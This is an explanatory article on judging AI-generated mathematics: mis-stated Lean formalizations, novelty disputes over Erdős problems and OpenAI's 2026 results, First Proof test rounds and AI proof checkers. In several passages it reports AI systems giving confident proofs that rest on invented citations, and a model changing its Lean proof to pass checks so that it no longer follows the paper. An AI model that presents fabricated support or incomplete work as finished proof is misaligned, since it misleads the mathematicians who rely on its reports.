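4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is still open, is that for every whole number n ≥ 2, the equation 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 17, one solution is 1/5 + 1/30 + 1/510. If someone types the equation into Lean and declares all four letters to be natural numbers, without specifying that the divisions should give fractions, Lean rounds each division down to a whole number, so 4/17 and 1/2 both become 0. The choice x = y = z = 2 then turns the equation into 0 = 0 + 0 + 0 for every n from 5 upward, and the cases 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would accept this proof of a theorem that has nothing to do with the conjecture.

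People also leave out conditions when they write in ordinary language. Fefferman's original text required the velocity in statements B and D to repeat in space, but didn't explicitly require this of the pressure. Without that condition, the velocity u = a(t), the same everywhere, solves the unforced equations if the pressure is −a′(t) · x. If a(t) is t/(1 − t) in one direction, the fluid starts at rest and its speed grows without bound as t approaches 1. This doesn't prove D, because the fluid could also stay at rest forever, and it isn't the kind of blowup the problem is about. An erratum rules out this example by requiring the pressure to repeat too.

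### Erdős problem 124

A formal statement can also match the published question accurately, but the published question may itself be the easy version. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal statement of problem 124 on Bloom's website of Erdős problems to Aristotle, a proof-finding system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle returned a Lean proof, which soon turned out to answer the easier of two related questions.

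Both questions start with different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List all their powers in order, including the zeroth power, which is 1, once for each number:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

The easier question is whether every large enough number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once. The answer is yes, and the proof is short:

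1. Take any entry m. For each d, the powers of d below m add up to at least (m − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series.
2. Adding these totals for all the d gives at least m − 1. So m is never more than 1 above the sum of the entries before it.
3. If the earlier entries can make every number up to some total S, and m is at most S + 1, then including m makes every number up to S + m. No gap ever appears.

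The harder question leaves out the 1s and requires that the numbers d have no common factor. The list then starts with 3, 4, 7 and 9, and it can't make 5, 6 or 8. Step 2 fails for the first entry, so a proof needs another way to show that the gaps eventually stop. Anyone who reported only that AI had solved Erdős problem 124 left out that Aristotle's proof did not settle this version.

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, carries the same risk on a larger scale. Most of its statements have no proof, so a mistake in one can go unnoticed until someone tries to prove it. An unexpectedly short proof of an old problem is therefore a good reason to check the Lean statement against the original problem before calling the proof an advance.

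### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even if the final statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the paper it accompanies, so checking it in Lean does not verify the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of that argument, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

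Bastounis and colleagues attribute such changes to the translation process, in which the AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, without any check that the code still follows the written reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, the AI even has an incentive to find a different proof.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of one function by m + 4 derivatives of another function, F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The paper and the code also prove different bounds on a pressure term, using different methods. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct.

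The first difference looks harmless. The paper's stronger bound seems to hold, because its four extra derivatives leave a convergent sum of terms of size (1 + |k|)^−3 over a two-dimensional grid of points k. F is also smooth, so a fifth derivative is always available. But a reader who wants to use the bound with m + 4 can't rely on Lean for it.

These examples don't give an error rate, because the authors chose lemmas where they suspected a mismatch. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical language is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. That argument concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often AI mistranslates ordinary papers. But Visser notes that OpenAI claimed Lean versions for about 42 per cent of its 722 October preprints, so the formal statement could differ from the written one in roughly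 300 papers.

### Questions that expose a mismatch

A reader can find many of these differences by asking four questions about the theorem and the conjecture:

1. Which objects does each one cover? An extra adjective in the theorem, such as "CM" or "two-dimensional", usually narrows it. Mathematicians have long known that the two-dimensional versions of A and B are true, but Fefferman says this gives no hint about three dimensions, because the main difficulties are absent.
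2. What does the theorem assume or allow that the conjecture doesn't? It helps to remove the extra ingredient and see what is left. If one removes the force from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes example, the fluid never moves.
3. What do "every" and "some" refer to, and in what order? Every smooth starting velocity gives an unforced flow that stays smooth for some length of time, but that time depends on the starting velocity. Statement A requires every such flow to stay smooth forever.
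4. Did anyone already know the weaker version? Fefferman lists A and B as known when the starting velocity is small enough. Jean Leray also proved in 1934 that the equations always have "weak" solutions, which need not be smooth. An announcement that "Navier–Stokes solutions exist" could be describing either of these older theorems.

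## Was the result already known?

A theorem can be correct, match its conjecture exactly and still add nothing because someone has already proved it. A proof checker can't detect this. Lean, for example, would accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes just as it would accept a proof of a new result.

A theorem's absence from Mathlib isn't evidence of novelty either. Mathlib covers only a tiny share of published mathematics, so it lacks most old theorems, along with many facts too trivial to add. To find out whether a result is new, somebody has to search the literature, which is so scattered that specialists regularly overlook known results.

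### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Thomas Bloom started his website of Erdős problems in 2023 as a personal list because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. The problems came from more than a thousand papers and from letters to other mathematicians. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 of them, 685 marked "open".

That label meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rough definition of it, that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a published solution without finding one. The label was unreliable before AI systems became involved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that some had been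 solved years earlier.

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to look for more published solutions. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems that had already been solved in print and ten others with noteworthy partial progress in the literature.

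The public announcement was very different. In a post on X, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. GPT-5 had in fact found existing papers that contained the solutions. "Found solutions" could describe that, but "previously unsolved" implied that it had found new proofs.

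Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explained what "open" meant on his site. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and most of the original posts disappeared.

The search was useful. Sawhney and Sellke point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems others had already solved, and GPT-5 found references that ordinary searches had missed. But finding them was not evidence that GPT-5 could have proved any of the ten theorems itself.

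### How often the answer was already in the literature

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia system on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers, of which mathematicians could grade 200. They judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of those answered a misstated or misread version of the problem. Eight of the 13 that answered the question Erdős meant were already in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to the published solution for five of these and produced a proof for the other three, but people later found earlier proofs of those three.

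That left five results that seemed new. The team had at one point counted nine, but the number fell as they searched further and outside experts read the results. None of these corrections involved a mistake in a proof. Feng and colleagues report that searching the literature and checking what each problem meant took longer than checking whether the proofs were correct. Quanta Magazine reports a final count of four new results and nine old ones, without explaining why it counts four new results rather than five.

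At most five of the solutions were new. One of the five, problem 652, follows immediately from published theorems, and the team's experts thought none of them would make a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had already discovered the other four and never published them. A short answer to an obscure question attracts little attention when a person finds it. Feng and colleagues think these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, which is why old solutions turn up so often.

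Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student who was also part of the DeepMind study, had the same experience in public. On Christmas Day 2025 he posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

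Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems, with separate categories for results that have a precedent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the counts up to the end of June 2026:

| Category | Cases | Comparable earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | None found |
| AI alongside the literature | 24 | Found afterwards |
| AI building on the literature | 37 | Known beforehand |
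| Humans and AI together | 116 | Varies |
| Literature search | 77 | The purpose of the search |

People contributed little to the 118 cases in the first three rows, and comparable earlier work exists for 61 of them, about half. Some of the 61 may still be new theorems, since comparable work need not be identical. Nobody has found a precedent for the other 57, but a case would move down a row if someone found an older paper with a comparable result.

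None of these counts is a success rate. Tao's record doesn't include every failed attempt, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading DeepMind's 13 out of 700 as the rate at which AI proves things, because eight of the 13 solutions already existed. Tao's record does suggest that literature searches now make up a smaller share of AI's contributions. By February 2026, AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature. By the end of June, literature searches made up only a quarter of the listed cases, though the two counts don't measure quite the same thing.

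### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 from an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. They include tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers that answers Erdős problem 183, and the first known example of a group that is not sofic. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also wrote a Lean proof of each result. The company put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

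These problems were far better known than most of those on Bloom's list, so an overlooked complete solution was much less likely. The dispute was about how much of each proof was new. OpenAI's original announcement claimed that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts objected to this claim after reading the nearly 250-page paper, saying that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing them properly.

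One of the two was the non-sofic group. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube, and its multiplication table records the result of making any two moves in turn. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its table as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. Benjamin Weiss later asked whether every countable group is sofic, and nobody had found one that isn't.

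HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network that employs the mathematician Gábor Kun, explains which parts of the proof were old. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the group is sofic. Finite networks then imitate it more and more accurately.
2. Part of the group has a kind of rigidity called property (T). Kun had proved that, after negligible changes, the networks for such a group split into expanders, which are pieces that are well connected throughout.
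3. Astra's argument matches separate expanders with one another and extracts a single expanding network that still gives a good imitation.
4. Kun and Andreas Thom had proved that a good enough imitation on one expander has a strong consequence. Any group that commutes with the rigid part must also have good finite approximations.
5. A carefully chosen copy of a known group, Thompson's group V, commutes with the rigid part but lacks those approximations. This is a contradiction, so the original group can't be sofic.

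Steps 2 and 4 come from papers of 2016 and 2019. Step 3 and the choice of group that makes step 5 work were new. HUN-REN has an interest in emphasising Kun's share, but it acknowledges that OpenAI's manuscript explicitly names both earlier theorems as principal inputs. HUN-REN published this on 5 August, a day before the date MathWorld gives for the revised manuscript, so the original version probably included the credit.

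Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, criticized the announcement rather than the paper. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, but that the publicity ignored them. He also thought the two earlier papers show that people had not reached a stalemate. A reader would understand "no progress" to mean that the field was stuck, yet one of the proof's two main inputs was only seven years old. One could still defend OpenAI's wording by taking "the main result" to mean the existence of a non-sofic group, which nobody had proved.

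The complaint about sphere packing was more serious because it concerned the paper itself. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as original. He called this a deliberate disregard for earlier work and said it pointed to research misconduct. His evidence concerns a missing credit and doesn't show that anyone left it out on purpose. Nor does it show that the new bounds were already known, since Miller claimed only the argument.

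OpenAI replaced the sentence about a decade without progress, and its announcement now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The spokesperson also promised small updates to the paper.

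Notebookcheck reports that Thom later asked OpenAI whether its training data included private ChatGPT sessions in which he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing the matching of expanders, the subject of step 3. Thom says the answer was misleading. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck published its report, and nobody has confirmed that the sessions contributed to the proof. If they did, the two mathematicians in Dresden would deserve some of the credit for the new step.

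### A known theorem, a known method or a new one

These cases show why "it was already known" can be a misleading objection. The theorem in Erdős problem 333 was known, so the AI proof answered no open question. But a second proof of a known theorem can be valuable if it is simpler or proves more, as Lamzouri's proof about the zeros on the critical line was.

Other results are new theorems proved by known methods. Barreto helped to obtain solutions to Erdős problems 401, 728 and 729 from the model GPT-5.2 Pro, and he stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. The model appears to have drawn on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The sphere-packing bounds are another example if Miller is right. Such results belong in a table of records, but they don't give other researchers a new tool.

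A new method is harder to recognise because it usually comes with much old material. It helps to mark each step of a proof as borrowed or new. For problem 652, almost nothing remains once the published theorems are removed. For the non-sofic group, the matching of expanders remains, and without it the theorem of Kun and Thom would not apply. Thom himself called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Within three weeks he and Kun had a paper on further non-sofic groups, and Fournier-Facio had one too, so the experts who knew the older ingredients best evidently thought the result worth building on.

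Missing citations make this sorting harder. A person who leaves out a source can be asked whether they had read it, but a language model may reproduce an argument from its training data with no record of its source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They found no sign in Aletheia's logs that it had copied the three solutions it rediscovered, but they accept that it could have absorbed them indirectly during training. Melanie Matchett Wood found that OpenAI's unit-distance proof contained ideas very similar to earlier work, without credit. She told Scientific American that omitting the credit would be "professional malpractice" for a human who had known that work.

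### How people check novelty

**Tables of records.** The quickest check is to look at a maintained list, such as Bloom's site or a table of the best bounds on a constant. This works well for quantities that many people follow, like the gap between primes. But a list contains only what its editors have noticed. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a new collection of open research problems, had to drop a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature. Tables also seldom record methods, so a table of sphere-packing bounds would not have revealed the overlap with Miller's paper.

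**Citation searches.** A more thorough check starts from the paper that posed the problem and follows the later papers that cite it. This fails when the solver didn't know about the problem. Erdős problem 1089 was answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had solved it. Marshall Hall could not have cited problem 707, because he published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Language models can find papers like these because they can match the content even when the wording differs.

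Some answers appear outside the research literature. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team. Authors can also forget their own work. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, contributed a problem to the First Proof trials of AI systems without remembering that an archived copy of his website contained a partial proof.

One way to check whether a result was already known is to ask the people who proved the last important result, since they usually know what has been tried, including things nobody published. Miller recognised his own argument within a week of OpenAI's release, so sending him the manuscript beforehand would probably have prevented that part of the dispute. Yuen, who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems, reacted to the ten results a day after their release in *On OpenAI and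 Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). But such people are few and busy, have a stake in how much credit their own work receives, and may miss a precedent from another field.

**Automated tools.** Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a program called AViD that tries to judge novelty with the help of Lean. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates each theorem in a paper into a Lean statement.
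2. Lean's automatic proof commands try to prove the statement. If one succeeds within a time limit of 10 to 30 seconds, AViD labels the theorem trivial.
3. Otherwise AViD searches Mathlib, and then two indexes of published theorems. One has 9.2 million statements, mostly from preprints, and the other has about 8.1 million from journals and textbooks, with journal articles going back to 1826.
4. A language model compares the closest matches with the theorem and decides whether any of them is equivalent to it.

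AViD can also compare a proof with one in Mathlib by counting the lemmas they have in common. Two proofs that √2 is irrational used 18 lemmas between them and shared five, so their distance is 1 − 5/18, or about 0.72. AViD counts any distance above 0.5 as a different proof. The distance depends on how people or models wrote the proofs in Lean, and may not reflect the underlying ideas. For example, two different proofs that there are infinitely many primes both became a call to the same Mathlib theorem.

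Porto tested AViD on papers their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. AViD translated four of these faithfully into Lean but found the earlier source for none, because the sources weren't in its indexes. Twelve withdrawn papers named the work they had duplicated, and Porto searched both indexes for those works by name and found none of them. Most dated from before 1991, and one was a result Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. A better comparison method can't find a theorem that isn't in the index, so a verdict of "new" from AViD is currently little evidence that a result is new.

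In the same small test, an early version of AViD also made errors in the other direction. It marked a 2012 paper as unoriginal because of a 2018 paper, and it matched three papers to themselves. Porto corrected both faults. More fundamentally, AViD examines one theorem at a time, so it can't detect novelty that lies in combining known results. It also compares proofs only with those in Mathlib, so it could not have traced an argument to Miller's paper unless someone had first formalized that argument in Mathlib.

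**Training dates.** Epoch AI (2026) uses a different safeguard in a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open when it collected them in August 2026. By late October, 17 had been solved. The latest published training cutoff for any tested model was June 2026, before any of those solutions existed, so the models can't have learned them in training. This doesn't rule out an older solution that nobody has connected with the problem, like Hall's 1947 counterexample.

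## How often are written AI proofs wrong, and who finds the errors?

Mathematicians and AI systems still write most proofs in ordinary prose, and journals rely on referees to check them. Referees also consider whether the argument is new and clear, and they rarely check every line. They tend to focus on the steps where they expect trouble, and they often take cited theorems on trust.

That approach suits human authors better than AI systems, which can go wrong in unexpected places. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University describes mistakes that no one who understood the words would make. Daniel Litt says the models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

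The error rate of AI proofs depends on the system, the problems and how many bad proofs people discarded before publication. The best measurements come from First Proof, a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems problems that the mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are not yet published.

### First Proof, round one

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try the questions for a week. The organisers had already tried them on public models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet*, these models gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

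The companies did better, though it was unclear by how much. When the answers came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more. The company had at first thought its proof of problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to have solved six problems, although experts disagreed about one of them.

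These scores are rough measurements. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer versions after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. Nobody formally graded the answers. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organisers, later put the number of problems solved by AI at "somewhere around six to eight" (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

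### First Proof, round two

For the second round the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted solved but unpublished problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. A human expert checked each of these proofs.
2. The authors tried their problems on several strong public models. The organisers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
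3. Each AI system got one attempt at all ten problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and two or three referees graded each solution.

The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro directly, along with three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton University.

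| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The organisers counted the first two grades as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed and 22 (56 per cent) failed. Nine of the failures came from Momus, whose developers say that technical faults corrupted the run. The other three systems failed on 13 of 29 (45 per cent). ProofCouncil has only nine results because OpenAI's servers returned errors on problem 6. The organisers think it would probably have passed that problem, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

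These percentages don't carry over to AI proofs in general. The organisers had removed every problem that the models in their preliminary tests could solve, which makes the failure rate higher than it would be on ordinary questions. But every problem they kept had a known proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may have no proof that short.

A solution could also pass without meeting a journal's standards. The referees had to give a correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already published. ProofCouncil adapted parts of his paper line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, and never cited it. The organisers say a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this, but the solution passed because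 the mathematics was right.

A pass also didn't always mean a complete answer. Problem 3 asked for which values of a probability p a certain inequality always holds. The human solution proves it for p up to 10^−46, although the authors suspect it is true up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for any whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. All three referees judged this partial result correct and new.

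### How the confident proofs failed

Many of the failed proofs gave routine steps in great detail but relied on a false citation for the hardest step. The clearest example is ChatGPT's answer to problem 4, which Larry Guth had contributed. ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's papers. The theorem does not appear in that paper, and it was essentially the statement ChatGPT had been asked to prove.

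ChatGPT's failure on problem 5 was harder to spot. The task was to decide whether a randomly disturbed equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT correctly answered that it can't and claimed a complete proof, but it used a published theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

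ProofCouncil, which also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model, solved problem 5 by a different route from the human proof. All three referees called its solution essentially flawless. Moonshot, built on the same model, failed, but its write-up included an acknowledgment of a gap in the argument. At least five of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. Readers lose much less time on those than on a false proof presented as finished.

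### How far the referees disagreed

The referees mostly agreed on whether a proof worked, but they disagreed more about how much effort a repair would take. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8 cited two papers for a claim it relied on, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They were divided between rejection and major revisions, and the editors chose rejection.

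To make such decisions more consistent, the organisers gave the referees a test for any solution with a mathematical gap. The solution needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the gap without anyone needing to check the correction. Otherwise, it needed major revisions. The rule is sensible, but the result depends on how easily each referee can imagine the missing argument.

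The editors' summaries describe no case in which one referee would have passed a solution that another would have failed. This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The referees worked in the same building, could ask each other about the mathematics, and could compare the AI solutions with a human one. A referee for a claimed solution to an open problem has no correct proof to compare it with.

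### Round three

The systems had improved by October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, answered seven. Another system used Kimi K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and all its solutions contained major errors. This round penalised wrong answers, so a system scored better by returning no answer than by returning a wrong one.

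First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This solved the problem with Schwartz's paper, where a single grade had to cover both a correct proof and a serious failure to give credit. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, including the half-plane theorem, and was far larger than anything First Proof had graded. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

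About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might be wrong. OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, although an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing both.

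OpenAI made its first withdrawals a day later, removing three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on its construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 more, whereas Visser counted 12 corrections. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Infobae's later report mentions corrections to errors that had invalidated a paper's conclusions, so at least some of the changes were serious.

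Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit. Infobae's later report, dated 29 November, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, and still lists only three withdrawn manuscripts.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. He expects the community will need time to accept the results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

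### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent) were withdrawn, and adding the 14 revisions brings the share to 2.4 per cent. These figures don't measure how many manuscripts contain errors, because people can only find errors in manuscripts they read closely.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs, or 21 manuscripts, are wrong. If experts had carefully read one in seven manuscripts, they would have found about three of the wrong ones. They would have found the same number if the error rate were 10 per cent and they had read one in fourteen. Some papers also get more attention than others. Many people examined the half-plane theorem within days, while a paper on an obscure question may not yet have had a careful reader.

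One sign error caused all three withdrawals, so they count as a single mistake. An error in a result that others depend on could invalidate a whole group of proofs. The 14 revisions, on the other hand, can make errors look more common than they are, since a revision may only update a citation.

The figures are an even weaker guide to how often the model itself is wrong, because OpenAI selected what to publish and the count leaves out discarded attempts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. He expects most of the published results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

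A random sample would give a better estimate. If experts picked 60 manuscripts at random, checked each one fully and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the manuscripts were wrong. Buzzard's 30 can't be used this way, because he chose them by subject and didn't check every proof.

Checking all 420 manuscripts would take far longer. In round two of First Proof, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time each. At that rate, the manuscripts would take around 650 days of expert time. This is probably an underestimate, since First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and its referees had a known proof to compare them with. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

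### An audit of the August results

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August have had closer attention. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 reports on them, at least one for each result. In the main results, it found no confirmed error that had survived further checking.

One early objection, to the proof about quantum parallel repetition, turned out to be the reviewer's mistake. The proof contains a condition on the average probability of failure, and the symbol for failure has a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about success, which would have made it wrong. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

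The main reservation concerns the eighth result, an inequality about the volumes of convex shapes. One report recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither report identified an error. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call the verification of this proof incomplete.

Their paper reviews existing reports, which vary in depth, and does not recheck the proofs. Three of the ten results have only one report. The reports also appear to come largely from the authors' own reviewing project, and some reviewers may have used AI, so the 18 reports are not 18 independent checks. All ten results also have Lean proofs, so a lack of errors in them is weak evidence that the October manuscripts without Lean proofs are correct.

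Later research separately supports some of the August results. The seventh result showed that a certain problem about grids of points is hard to approximate even within a factor of n^(1/400). Song then proved that it is hard to approximate even within a factor of almost n^(1/8), which implies the seventh result if both papers define the problem in the same way. Zhou independently found a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which the fourth result had also disproved, but this doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples.

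### AI systems as proof checkers

With so few referees available, using AI systems to check the proofs is appealing. A checker can fail by accepting a wrong proof (false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (false rejection). In the most favourable result, from An and colleagues, the prover in the QED system wrote 214 candidate proofs and its verifier accepted 17. The experts who had posed the problems then confirmed all 17.

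This is a good result from a small sample reported by the system's developers. Even if 16 per cent of the proofs a checker accepted were wrong, a set of 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about once in 20 tries. The 17 proofs were probably not independent, because QED solved only five research projects and some of the proofs must have been for the same project. The false rejection rate is also unknown, since some of the 197 rejected proofs may have been correct.

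Aletheia's checking step did much worse on the Erdős problems. Mathematicians found that more than two thirds of the approved answers they graded were wrong.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Aletheia, because the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many correct proofs there were to begin with. Take a checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 proofs:

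| Correct proofs among the 1,000 | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The checker is equally good in both cases. Aletheia was unlikely to solve most of the problems it attempted, so even a fairly strict checker could have let through more wrong answers than right ones. Anyone who uses AI to look for proofs of famous conjectures will have the same problem.

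QED's design reduces some of the risks. The verifier sees the problem and the finished proof but not the prover's reasoning. It first compares the statement word by word with the original, to catch a proof of an easier problem, and each cited theorem with its source. It then checks the argument step by step. In the developers' experience, a single AI agent that has to check everything at once gives too little attention to each part and misses important errors.

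The hardest risk to remove is that the checker tends to miss the same errors as the author. An and colleagues found in early trials that a model missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate session, but they don't report how often. Their 17 out of 17 result came from a run in which GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, so it doesn't show whether a different model would have checked them better.

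In First Proof's second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot, which is built on it, went wrong in the same way on problem 3. Each reduced the problem to two lemmas of the same kind and attributed them to papers that don't contain them. The referees found an explicit counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas, and ChatGPT's version of that lemma would imply a conjecture that is still open. Either system, if used to check the other's proof, might well have accepted it because the argument resembled its own.

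The two systems also passed the same five problems, although Moonshot's run cost $4,799 and ChatGPT's cost $117. The harnesses included citation checks, but the referees still found many missing or wrong citations.

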